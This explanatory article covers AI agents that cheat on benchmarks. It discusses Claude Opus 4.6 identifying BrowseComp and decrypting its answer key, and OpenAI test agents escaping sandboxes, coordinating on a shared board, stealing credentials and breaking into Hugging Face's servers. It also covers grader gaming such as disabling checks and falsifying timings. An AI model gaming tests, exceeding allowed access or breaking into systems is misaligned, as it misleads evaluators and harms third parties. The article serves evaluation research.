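# AI agents that go after a test's answer key instead of solving the task

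## What does it mean for an agent to go after the answer key?

AI developers, their customers and government institutes measure what a language model can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Early benchmarks mostly asked a model questions and marked its replies. Many now test agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools, such as web search or a shell (a program that runs typed commands), so they can take many steps on their own.

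An agent with tools can do the task it is given, but it can also look for the expected answer or for a way to fool the program that marks the test. In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 decrypted the answers to BrowseComp, a web research benchmark. The same year, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Milder versions of this behavior occur in ordinary test runs.

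### One task from prompt to score

Consider an invented task from a benchmark that tests how well agents find obscure facts on the web: "Which engineer designed a railway bridge that a flood destroyed within two years of its opening, and later published a handbook on beekeeping?" The benchmark's writers know the answer because they started with the engineer, Anton Reisz, and wrote the question from facts about him. They save the question and his name side by side in a data file. The *Tutorial* for Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls these two fields "input" and "target". Together, the targets make up the answer key, which is the set of stored expected answers, or reference solutions, against which evaluators score the benchmark.

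When a run starts, the testing software sends the agent the input and withholds the target. The agent reasons, runs a search and reads the results, repeating these steps until it submits a name. It works inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach, but this sandbox has to allow web access because the test measures web research. The software saves a transcript, a record of the agent's actions and their outputs during the run. Sometimes the transcript includes the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it acts or answers.

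The scorer, the program or model that decides whether a submission passes, then compares the submitted text with the target. A simple scorer checks whether "Anton Reisz" appears in the submission. Where the wording of a right answer can vary, a model judges whether the submission matches the target. Neither method checks how the agent found the name, so an agent passes whether it pieced the name together from flood reports and an old beekeeping journal or opened the data file. Evaluators can also grade the transcript. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends this for some coding tests, in addition to a pass-or-fail check of the result.

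The run also has a token budget, the most tokens an agent may use on one task. A token is a short piece of text, and tokens are the usual measure of inference compute, the computation a model uses while working on a task. Evaluators can also cap messages, time or money. With a small budget, the agent in the example might manage a dozen searches and a guess. With a very large one, it can keep going long after the obvious searches have failed. The budget doesn't restrict how the agent uses its tokens.

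Other benchmarks keep their answers in other forms. In a hacking test, the answer is usually a flag, a secret string that an agent must retrieve to prove that its attack worked. In a coding test, the scorer typically runs automatic tests on the agent's code. The benchmark may also have a reference solution, which Anthropic describes as a known working output that passes every check.

Benchmark writers make mistakes, so it helps to have a reference solution, which proves that someone can solve the task. If whoever wrote the bridge question mixed up two engineers, nobody in the historical record fits the description, yet the data file still lists a name as the answer. The question is then an impossible task, meaning one that no agent can solve in the intended way, usually because of an unnoticed fault in the benchmark. Apart from a lucky guess, an agent can pass only by using the answer key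 or exploiting the scorer. When a strong model fails a task on every one of many attempts, Anthropic advises evaluators to suspect the task before the agent.

### What counts as cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests AI models for the government. Its researchers searched their old transcripts for cases where agents had passed by cheating. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman write that CAISI defines evaluation cheating as when a model "exploits a gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure" and how evaluators built the task, with a solution that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide this behaviour into two kinds.

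In solution contamination, the agent finds information that reveals the solution. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* describes runs on Cybench, a set of puzzles from past hacking competitions. Contestants have since explained many of these puzzles online, and OpenAI's GPT-5 found one such write-up and submitted the flag, or answer, given there. In grader gaming, the agent exploits the scoring. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, was asked to fix a bug that made a program's built-in check fail. It disabled the check instead, and the scorer passed the result. CAISI found one kind of cheating or the other in at least 0.1% to 4.8% of runs, depending on the benchmark.

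Contamination and grader gaming can be hard to tell apart, because an agent may find the answer inside the scoring program. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes them by the effect of the agent's action. In contamination, the agent learns something about the answer. In grader gaming, the answer stays the same, but the action changes how the scorer treats it. The paper keeps them apart because the remedies differ. Contamination calls for isolating the agent and reading its transcripts, while grader gaming calls for redesigning the scorer. One run can contain both. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, a group that tests frontier models, describes a run in which OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. The model found the correct result, which the scoring program had already worked out, and returned it.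 It also interfered with the timing so that its code appeared almost infinitely fast. Under the rule in *Benchmark Contamination*, copying the result is contamination and falsifying the timing is grader gaming.

Under CAISI's definition, a departure from the evaluator's intent is enough to count as cheating, whatever the model's motive. NIST's *Background* to the examples explains that CAISI does not ask whether the model broke an explicit rule or should have understood that a solution was out of bounds. The UK institute, AISI, uses a narrower definition. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope, or against its rules, that reaches the goal by a shortcut or unintended solution. AISI, too, uses the word without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. Suppose the bridge agent has not been told to avoid any sites and comes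 across a forum post that gives the question and its answer. Its pass no longer measures research skill, so CAISI's definition covers it. It is doubtful that AISI's does, since the agent only searched the web, as the task required. CAISI's definition seems more useful for deciding whether to believe a score, and AISI's for deciding whether a model keeps within limits.

Not every unintended solution is cheating. Anthropic reports that in a flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the booking policy that served the customer better than the expected solution. The scorer marked this as a failure, so the gap in the benchmark lowered the model's score instead of raising it.

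### From accident to break-in

Agents put very different amounts of effort into getting stored answers. Some find them by accident, when they search for the facts in a question and one of the results happens to contain the question itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this on medical exam questions, which study sites and forums copy freely. They distinguish search results that only point towards a benchmark, pages that contain a question's wording or source without the answer, and pages that contain both question and answer. On one set, MedMCQA, Alibaba's research agent was right on 98% of the questions for which it had retrieved both question and answer, and on 84% of those for which the search results only pointed towards benchmark material. The 14-point gap is a rough measure of how much the leak helped, because the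 two groups of questions may not be equally hard.

None of this requires intent. The search engine picks the results, and it may return a page from a dataset-hosting site for an ordinary medical query. Wang and colleagues read too much into such a result when they treat it as a sign that the agent was after the benchmark.

Looking for the answer takes slightly more effort, often just one further query or a read through the files in the sandbox. GPT-5's hunt for Cybench write-ups is an example. The agent shows intent in a thin sense, because it directs its actions at an existing solution instead of at the problem. Even so, transcripts can be hard to interpret. When o3 had to fix a bug in a public software library, it fetched a newer version of the library that already contained the fix. A human programmer might well do the same at work, but NIST counts the copied fix as contamination because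 the benchmark recreates a moment before the fix existed, when a programmer could not have looked it up.

Some benchmark writers encrypt their published answers so that searches can't find them in readable form. To read the answers, an agent has to suspect that its question comes from a test, work out which test, find the encrypted file and decrypt it. Claude Opus 4.6 did all of this on BrowseComp, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*. An agent wouldn't do this by accident, because the later steps make sense only if it is trying to get the answer key.

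Breaking into a system that may hold the answers takes the most effort. It also takes intent, though the agent may be looking for something other than the key. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked.

Angulo and colleagues classify the same behavior by the boundary an agent crosses to reach the answers, which may be inside the test environment, on the open web, or behind a barrier the agent must first defeat. The forum post and the encrypted BrowseComp file fall into one class because both are on the open web. This grouping is useful to an evaluator choosing controls, but it obscures how much further the agent went with the encrypted file, which is what matters if the concern is persistence.

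An agent can also intend to obtain an answer without knowing that doing so is forbidden. For example, it can decrypt a file on purpose while treating the task as a puzzle in which any method is allowed. Angulo and colleagues write that to say a model cheated "names an outcome, not a motive".

### Memorised answers and supplied answers

People often confuse this behaviour with training-data contamination, in which the model's training text already contained benchmark questions or their answers. A model that has memorised Anton Reisz's name can submit it without searching. The score is misleading in the same way, but the agent has done nothing during the test to get the answer.

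Developers can keep a benchmark out of training data by holding it back, or by writing it after they have trained the model. NIST points out that neither step protects against an agent that finds the answers during the run. Angulo and colleagues add that contamination during a test is specific to one run, so the same benchmark may give a sound score in one run and a worthless score in another where the agent had web access and found the solutions. The benchmark's creators therefore cannot vouch for a score that somebody else produces.

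Answers can also come from the people who built the agent's software. Every model runs inside a harness, the program that gives it instructions, passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. Anthropic stresses that a test of an agent is always a test of model and harness together. If a company copied benchmark answers into the harness's instructions, the agent would read them along with everything else it was told. The score would be just as false, but the company would have cheated rather than the agent. Angulo and colleagues' definition only partly fits this case. They count any answer that arrives during the run, through any channel, but they describe the whole category as active acquisition by the model, and here the model is simply given the answers.

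### A form of reward hacking

Going after the answer key is a case of reward hacking, which means earning a high score or reward in a way the designers did not intend. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method that has a program try many actions and strengthens those that earn reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known early example, in which a program playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets over and over. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, but it outscored human players by about 20% without finishing the race.

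METR notes that the term does not quite fit tests, because a model under evaluation receives no reward for its score. The behavior is more likely a habit from training that carries over to tests resembling the training tasks. METR also notes that the boat's program had no general knowledge and so could not tell what its designers wanted, whereas current language models can usually describe the intended solution.

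### What a false pass does to a safety decision

A developer may use a hacking benchmark to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If the model passed by finding flags online, the developer will overestimate its skill at the attacks in the test and may restrict it for the wrong reason. When the test measures a useful skill, such as finding security flaws before attackers do, the same error leads people to rely on a skill the model may not have. AISI is most concerned about fields where success is hard to verify, such as AI safety research. A model that satisfies the scorer without solving a safety problem could mislead the people deciding whether the next model is safe.

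Marking the exposed runs as failures does not fully correct the score, because an agent that took the flag from a write-up might have been able to get it properly. If many runs are like this, evaluators may have no usable estimate. AISI cites METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected. Cheating also distorts comparisons between models. NIST observes that a loophole in effect penalises models that keep to the intent of the instructions, so a buyer who relies on the ranking may choose the model that cheats more.

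A published score alone seldom shows whether any of this has happened. Angulo and colleagues had two outside readers review developers' model reports, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations. In 21 of these documents, the model could reach outside information during the test, but only one fully described the controls against answers picked up during the run. The readers often disagreed about how to code the descriptions of these controls, so the count is approximate.

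## How did Claude Opus 4.6 come to decrypt the BrowseComp answers?

On March 6, 2026, Anthropic lowered the BrowseComp scores it had published for Claude Opus 4.6 a month earlier. An improved check of the transcripts had found runs in which the agent reached answers in ways the benchmark's writers never intended, including two in which it decrypted the answer key.

### Questions written backwards

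BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers. According to *LakeQA* (2026), a paper that describes it among other benchmarks, each question's writer started with a known fact and added conditions until only one answer fitted. The writer then had to confirm that neither up to five simple searches nor the leading models of the time could find the answer. If another person found it within ten minutes, the writer added more conditions.

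Inspect Evals' *BrowseComp*, the documentation for a public version of the test, gives an example in the same style. The question asks for a 1995 film and describes it only through its star, who once played a character called Victoria and, two years after the 1998 World Cup, married the man who had scored the winning team's last goal. The answer is *La nouvelle tribu*. The title is slow to find from the question but quick to check.

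People find the real questions hard too. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), annotators using only web search solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions they tried, and they had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 1.9% with web access in the original results, which Inspect Evals lists, while Opus 4.6 later scored more than 80%.

OpenAI published the whole dataset online but encrypted the questions and answers. Each entry also contains a canary, a unique string that benchmark writers plant in test data so that developers can later spot the data in a training set. BrowseComp also uses the canary as the decryption key. The decryption code is public too, because other evaluators need it to run the test.

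### The longest run

Anthropic ran the benchmark in two ways, described in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6. In the first, a single agent worked on each question with a budget of up to 10 million tokens. Whenever its working text reached 50,000 tokens, the software had the model summarise it, so the agent could continue past the amount of text it can hold at once.

In the second, an orchestrator agent split up the work and handed it to sub-agents. The orchestrator could do nothing else itself, but the sub-agents could search the web, open pages and run code. Code helps an agent sift through search results, but it also meant that a sub-agent with an encrypted file could write a program to decrypt it.

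Both runs that ended in decryption used the multi-agent set-up. The longer one began as ordinary research. The Decoder reports that the agent processed about 30 million tokens and searched dozens of platforms in twelve languages. After hundreds of failed searches, the agent wrote that it would try "a completely new approach" and that the question might come from GAIA, another benchmark for AI agents.

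The agent suspected that the question came from a test because it was so specific. This was a good clue, since people looking for a film's name rarely describe the film through a detail like a footballer's wedding. BrowseComp questions are hard because they combine many conditions, which also makes them look like test questions to anyone who considers why somebody would ask them.

The agent also considered that the question might have no answer and be meant to test whether an AI would admit defeat. If it had settled on this explanation, it could have reported that it had found nothing. Instead, it kept looking for the benchmark. It compared its question with 122 from GAIA, ruled GAIA out, and worked through a list of other known benchmarks. Eventually it sent sub-agents to find BrowseComp and a way to decrypt it.

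The agent got the decryption method and the key from the public code and wrote its own program to apply them. Its web tool could not process the encrypted file's format, so the agent looked for another copy, found one on Hugging Face, and decrypted all 1,266 answers, although it needed only one.

Before submitting that answer, the agent confirmed it with a normal web search. In the other successful run, it submitted the decrypted answer without checking. The check makes the first answer more trustworthy, but it does little to make the score valid, because BrowseComp is supposed to measure how well an agent finds answers that are, by design, easy to verify.

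Press accounts put the total for the longest run at 40.5 million tokens. If so, about a quarter of those tokens went to identifying the test, obtaining the data and checking the answer. The orchestrator could use at most 1 million tokens, so the sub-agents must have processed nearly all of the total. Each sub-agent could hold 200,000 tokens, so it would take almost 200 full sub-agents to account for their share. There may have been fewer, since token counts often include the same text again each time a model rereads it.

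Anthropic found that a single agent finishes most questions without using up its limit of 10 million tokens. The longest multi-agent run used more than four times that limit.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) cites the case as one in which agents began to recognise the test after processing approximately 30 million tokens. That figure comes from one run on one question, so it does not establish a threshold, and an agent with a budget of 5 million tokens might also become suspicious.

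Anthropic considers this the first documented case of a model that started without knowing which benchmark it faced, then identified the benchmark and solved it by working backwards. Nobody had told Opus 4.6 that this question came from BrowseComp, but the model may well have read about the benchmark, because its training text ran to May 2025, a month after BrowseComp came out.

### The attempts that failed

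On 16 other questions, the agent tried the same thing and did not get the answers. Login requirements blocked six attempts, and three ended at files that the agent's tools could not read as text, according to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a critical post on a security blog that takes the numbers from Anthropic's account.

In four cases, according to The Decoder, the search for the benchmark completely replaced the research, and the agent never gave a usable answer. So the strategy can also lower a score. An agent loses nothing by looking for an answer key after it has spent 30 million tokens on a hard question and given up, but if it drops a promising line of research to do so, it may miss a question it could have solved.

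In total, the agent went looking for the benchmark on 18 of the 1,266 questions (1.4%) and succeeded on two of them. Anthropic takes the fact that the 18 runs arrived at the strategy independently as a sign of a reproducible pattern. This does rule out a single freak run, but it is weaker evidence about agents in general, because all 18 runs used the same model and tools, on questions that look artificial in the same way.

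### The corrected scores

The improved check flagged 11 of Opus 4.6's multi-agent answers. Two came from the runs that decrypted the key. The other nine were ordinary leaks, where the agent came across the answer unencrypted on the web. Encrypting the official file does not prevent these leaks, because anyone who has decrypted a question can publish it online with its answer.

In the multi-agent set-up, the agent tried to find the benchmark on 18 of 1,266 questions, or 1.4%. The Decoder wrongly gives this rate as 0.87%, which is 11 questions, so its figure must include the nine ordinary leaks and leave out the failed attempts. The article's single-agent rate, 0.24%, is three questions. Anthropic describes those three as additional cases that its earlier check had missed, so the two rates may not be fully comparable as evidence about the effect of compute.

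Anthropic then corrected the scores. For the multi-agent runs, it blocked the pages that had leaked answers and ran the flagged questions again. For the single-agent runs, it marked the flagged answers wrong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a less capable model from the same month, reports the same corrections.

| Model and set-up | Answers flagged | What Anthropic did | Old score | New score |
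|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Ran them again; 8 still right | 86.81% | 86.57% |
| Opus 4.6, single agent | 3 | Marked them wrong | 83.97% | 83.73% |
| Sonnet 4.6, multi-agent | 11 | Ran them again; 5 still right | 82.62% | 82.07% |
| Sonnet 4.6, single agent | 9 | Marked them wrong | 74.72% | 74.01% |

Three of the four corrections match the counts exactly. For example, Opus 4.6's multi-agent score fell from 1,099 right answers to 1,096. The exception is Sonnet 4.6's multi-agent score. If 5 of 11 answers were still right, the model should have lost six, but the published drop equals seven, a difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point.

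The corrections are small mainly because the benchmark is large. Each question is worth 0.08 points, so even marking all 11 of Opus 4.6's flagged answers wrong would have lowered the score by less than one point, to 85.94%. The re-run reduced the loss further, because the agent could find most of these answers without the leak. The multi-agent score remains 2.8 points above the single-agent score after both are corrected.

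Marking an answer wrong is the stricter of the two corrections because it assumes that the agent could not have solved the question properly. This probably makes the single-agent scores slightly too low. A re-run is fairer, but it gives the agent a second attempt, and chance affects that result too.

The re-runs also suggest that the flagged questions were harder than average. Sonnet 4.6 got 45% of them right, against 82% on the whole benchmark, and Opus 4.6 got 73%, against 87%. This is weak evidence, since each model had only 11 flagged questions, but it fits the obvious explanation that an agent is more likely to run into a leak, or go looking for one, when ordinary searching has failed. If so, a benchmark made up entirely of questions this hard could lose much more than a quarter of a point.

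### Was anything cracked?

The Decoder reported in its headline that Claude cracked the encryption, but a flyingpenguin post argues that there was nothing to crack. The key is in the same file as the data, anyone can download the file without logging in, and the decryption code is public. The post calls this obfuscation rather than encryption, and accuses Anthropic of exaggerating what Claude did, which was to copy a short function and apply it to the data.

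The facts behind the objection are right. According to Inspect Evals, each entry contains a question, a target answer and the canary that evaluators use for decryption, so an agent that has the file also has the key. "Decrypted" is still accurate, since it is the normal word for turning encrypted text back into readable text with a key, however easy that is. "Cracked" is wrong if it means breaking a cipher without the key.

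The post also treats the design as an embarrassing mistake by OpenAI, which is less convincing. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023) recommended this design in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, advising benchmark writers to encrypt their test data with any simple method and publish the key next to it. They wanted to keep the data away from the automatic crawlers that collect training text. A weak cipher with a published key is enough for this, because a crawler that copies pages in bulk does not look for a key. Publishing the key also lets any evaluator run the test.

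Jacovi and colleagues stated that their method assumes evaluators and developers all want clean test data and will not try to cheat. They left defenses against adversaries to other researchers. Anthropic fits that assumption, since it wanted a valid score and corrected the one it had. But they did not account for the model going after the data during a test. Opus 4.6 could read the documentation, write the program and look for another copy of the file, and it had a question it could not answer any other way.

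flyingpenguin makes a further argument, that real access controls stopped the agent and only the fake one failed. The six attempts that ended at a login support this. The three that ended at an unreadable file do not, because the file format was a limitation of the agent's web tool and not a control on the data. In the longest run, the agent got past the same obstacle by finding a second copy. The post itself calls that step "the genuinely interesting finding".

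The dispute also leaves out the hardest part of what the agent did, which was to work out that the question came from BrowseComp. Someone who already knows this can look up the answer in minutes, but the agent had only the text of the question, which did not mention a benchmark. A stronger cipher would not have made the test harder to identify.

### Whether it was an alignment failure

Anthropic does not consider the episode an alignment failure, meaning a case of a model acting against what its developers want. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's reason is that nobody had restricted how the model could search. The agent had web access and could run code, and it used both to get the answer.

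This is a fair defense against the charge of breaking a rule, because there was no rule, but it does not make the answers valid. The two runs are clearly cheating under CAISI's definition, since decrypting an answer does not show skill at web research, and at most borderline under AISI's narrower one. Anthropic seems to make a similar distinction. It calls the software that flagged the runs a "cheating detection pipeline" and threw out the answers, but it does not blame the model.

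The lack of a rule is a weaker excuse for an agent that has concluded it is being tested. A student in an exam knows without being told that the marking scheme is off limits. Opus 4.6 went for the key after identifying its question as a likely test item, though it may still have assumed that any method was allowed. The reasoning that The Decoder quotes fits this reading, because it mentions the benchmark as one more lead after hundreds of dead ends and doesn't mention permission.

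In February, Anthropic had already reported that Opus 4.6 was at times "overly agentic" when writing code or operating a computer, and took risky actions without first asking the user. It judged the problem too mild to affect the release. The BrowseComp runs look like the same excessive eagerness to finish a task, in a setting where it did little damage. Anthropic is likewise concerned about how far a model might go to complete a task, especially in long and expensive runs on hard problems. It has asked other researchers to assume that models will keep finding new ways to the answers, and to keep revising their tests accordingly.

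## What did OpenAI's agents do on ExploitGym, and what were they looking for?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym escaped their sandboxes and spent more than two days inside Hugging Face's systems. Like Claude Opus 4.6, they were trying to pass a test without doing the work it measures, but Claude used only the public web and did not break into any systems. It is less clear what the OpenAI agents hoped to find at Hugging Face, and OpenAI's account differs from that of the outside researchers it allowed to investigate.

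### What ExploitGym tests

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Many flaws only make a program crash, and turning a crash into control of the computer is often very hard. Its 898 tasks use flaws that people had found in real software. Of the tasks, 520 come from ordinary programs, such as video and encryption software, 185 from the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and similar browsers, and 193 from the core of the Linux operating system. For each task, the agent gets the program, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it. It has to develop these into an attack that runs its own code on a separate target machine.

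An agent proves that its attack worked by retrieving a flag, which is stored on the target machine where only a successful attack should reach it. In the published version of the benchmark, a pass also requires a second agent, the judge, to read the transcript and find that the attack used the specified flaw.

The judge is needed because real programs tend to have several flaws, and a strong agent may find an easier flaw than the one in its instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags in the paper's tests, but the judge accepted only 120 of them. Checking flags alone would have credited the model with 75% more tasks. The judge also seems accurate. On 58 transcripts that two authors labelled by hand, one version of the judge agreed with them every time and another agreed 56 times. An agent that read the paper would have had good reason to expect the judge to catch it.

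ExploitGym's creators do not have a working attack for every task, because writing one is so difficult, and they warn that some of the flaws may not be exploitable. Wijk and colleagues report that the creators estimate 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible.

### Why the safeguards were off

OpenAI's public products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues ran ExploitGym with the default filters on, the filters stopped every attack that GPT-5.5 attempted, in 88% of cases before the agent had used any tools. The team therefore ran its main experiments with the filters disabled, under programs that give approved security researchers wider access.

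OpenAI did the same in its own tests because it wanted to know the most its models could do before it chose safeguards for their release. It tested two models. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on public sale, but here it ran without the filters. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained, among other things, to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI adds in its August 2026 technical report that both models also lacked its usual product instructions and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions.

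Without the filters, the sandbox was the main barrier between the agents and the wrong target. It gave them no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through a service that all the sandboxes shared. OpenAI also let many of its agents run for several days, whereas ExploitGym stopped most runs after two hours.

### From July 7 to July 13

Most of the evidence about the following week comes from OpenAI's technical report and from Wijk and colleagues, who visited OpenAI's premises to study transcripts of the incident. Two of the three work at METR, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

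On July 7, OpenAI restarted some of its hacking tests, which it had paused after agents overloaded the shared service. Over the next few days it launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, each supposed to work alone.

On July 8, some agents got past the network limits and reached the public internet. That evening, one agent concluded that its task was impossible. It had noticed traces of other agents in the shared service, so it left a request for help there. Others found the message and answered. "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board," one wrote in its chain of thought. Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted almost 1,200 more.

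On July 9, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work to other agents, eventually coordinating hundreds of them. Most of this work went into finding a general way to make the scorer accept unearned passes. Some agents risked their runs or ended them early so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked.

The same day, agents took over a workspace that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the internet, and used it as a base for what followed. A source told Axios that the workspace was part of the infrastructure for CyberGym, an older benchmark that shares many tasks with ExploitGym. Modal told Axios that its own platform was not compromised.

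On July 10, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Some agents first requested access to private datasets through the normal process, and a few got it.

The break-in itself began early on July 11, when an agent used a software flaw to get internal files from a Hugging Face server. Within hours, the share of agents on the channel working on Hugging Face rose from about a fifth to more than 90%. That afternoon another agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and less than 13 hours later the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

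At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators identified as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended these runs, but they do not know which. The remaining agents then copied private benchmark files and some of Hugging Face's source code. Hugging Face locked them out on July 13.

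About 1,200 agents used the channel, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. Most of the agents that OpenAI launched never used the channel. The investigators studied only agents that had used it, so their findings don't show whether the others did their tasks honestly.

About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the attack was not purely the work of an experimental prototype. Sol had a larger share of the transcripts that OpenAI picked out because the agent had used the channel, at 122 of 1,196. These shares do not show which model was more likely to join, since that depends on how many agents OpenAI launched on each. According to OpenAI, one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face machine, and two others retrieved rows from private datasets.

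### What the agents took

Hugging Face later recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from July 9 to July 13, according to its summary, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The figure is a minimum because it counts only actions in logs that Hugging Face found on the agents' outside base and could match with its own. Most of these actions failed, reports Fortune (2026), drawing on the same account. Thousands of failures might make a human intruder give up, but Hugging Face observed that agents can test more routes than people and replace a failed one faster.

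According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and internal messaging system. They also copied private CyberGym files, the largest of which was 731 megabytes.

Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or CyberGym, and some technical records of search queries. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. One agent changed a private code repository, but the change never reached the running service.

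The agents could have done far more harm with the access they had. One had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but it decided not to use the key for that. The agents' goals limited the damage at least as much as Hugging Face's defenses did.

In an update to its first report, OpenAI (2026) said agents had also used exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts, each on a different outside service. By July 19, agents in later runs had gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI says this activity did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

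### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the break-in public on July 16. The company knew by then that autonomous agents were responsible, but it did not know whose they were or that they came from a developer's own capability test. It thought the agents might be using a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had defeated, or a freely downloadable model without restrictions.

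OpenAI did not know either. On July 17, as a worried customer, it asked Hugging Face whether the intruders had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later an internal alert led OpenAI's security staff to the ExploitGym runs. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, so the two companies had been investigating the same incident.

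OpenAI announced its role on July 21. It has since stopped all use of the research model, encrypted it and blocked its own researchers from accessing it.

### The first explanation: stolen answers

According to OpenAI's announcement, once the agents were online, they guessed that Hugging Face might host ExploitGym's solutions and broke in to get them. OpenAI wrote that all the evidence showed the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym".

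Hugging Face came to the same view in its technical account of July 27, believing that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the test solutions instead of solving the tasks. This was a sensible inference from what the company could see. The intruders had reached deep enough into its systems to take many customers' data, but the only customer datasets they opened were about hacking benchmarks.

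But Hugging Face inferred the agents' purpose from their actions, and agents could download the same data for different reasons. Hugging Face also became less sure of what the agents had taken. It first described the five datasets as "the set of ExploitGym/CyberGym challenge solutions", a phrase that Axios quotes. In the version that Schneier reprinted a few days later, it refers only to datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to the two benchmarks' challenges and solutions. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* confirms that Hugging Face corrected the description after publication.

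### The second explanation: the scorer

Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' chains of thought, concluded instead that the agents already had the answers by the time of the break-in, at least in the form the scorer required.

According to a short summary by Wijk and colleagues, the agents had a universal cheat within four hours of the first message on the main channel. They had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could reconstruct the flag for any task without attacking anything. One agent captured its real flag and confirmed that the reconstructed one matched. This was two days before anyone broke into Hugging Face.

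The agents thought the flags alone would not be enough. They had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes the judge, and they expected it to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained by exploiting the specified flaw. They considered an agent spoiled if it had seen its reconstructed flag, because the judge might notice where the flag first appeared. Agents on the channel sometimes warned newcomers not to look at their flags.

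As far as the investigators could establish, OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag and did not run the judge the agents expected. An agent that submitted its reconstructed flag would have passed.

The agents were wrong about this, but they had reason to believe it. The published benchmark does use such a judge, and OpenAI had told them in its instructions that they would fail if they used any method other than the specified flaw. They could not easily have found out that OpenAI had left the judge out.

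The agents had flags and reason to fear a judge, but they did not know how the scoring worked. They had been trying to find out since July 9, through experiments in which some of them gave up their own runs. Hugging Face was another possible source, since it might hold records of earlier ExploitGym runs that showed how the scorer treated them. Some agents also hoped that part of the scorer, or the target machines, might run on Hugging Face's systems. The investigators could not find out why they thought so. The agent that had coordinated much of the earlier work had other agents look for such a connection, and it seemed to lose interest in the attack when they found none.

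To measure how common this motive was, the investigators had AI agents analyze the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. Most of the 100 had several reasons for joining.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer, see its code or reach it directly | 97 |
| To find a solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
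| To get credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| To look around for anything useful | 44 |
| To carry out work that another agent had assigned | 25 |
| To get their target machine reset | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The analysis also identified one main reason for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records of other runs for about 30%.

The top two reasons applied to 97 and 89 of the 100 agents, so at least 86 had both. For most agents, then, the 60% and 30% depend on judging which of the two reasons mattered more. That is harder than judging whether an agent had a given reason, so these percentages deserve less confidence than the counts in the table.

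### The agents that did want solutions

Some of the agents that mattered most to the attack may belong with the 30%. The search for Hugging Face credentials started on July 9, when the agent that had founded the channel noticed a restricted dataset on the site. The dataset contained records of another company's model working on CyberGym, and the agent thought they might be useful. The agent that first ran code on Hugging Face's servers, and later became a leading coordinator, reasoned that it "could retrieve prior agents' hidden logs for exact task". It added that even failed attempts might contain new ideas. This reasoning sounds more like looking for help with the task than studying the scorer.

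OpenAI found similar evidence from before the break-in. On July 8, agents were asking on the channel for public material about the tests that might be on Hugging Face.

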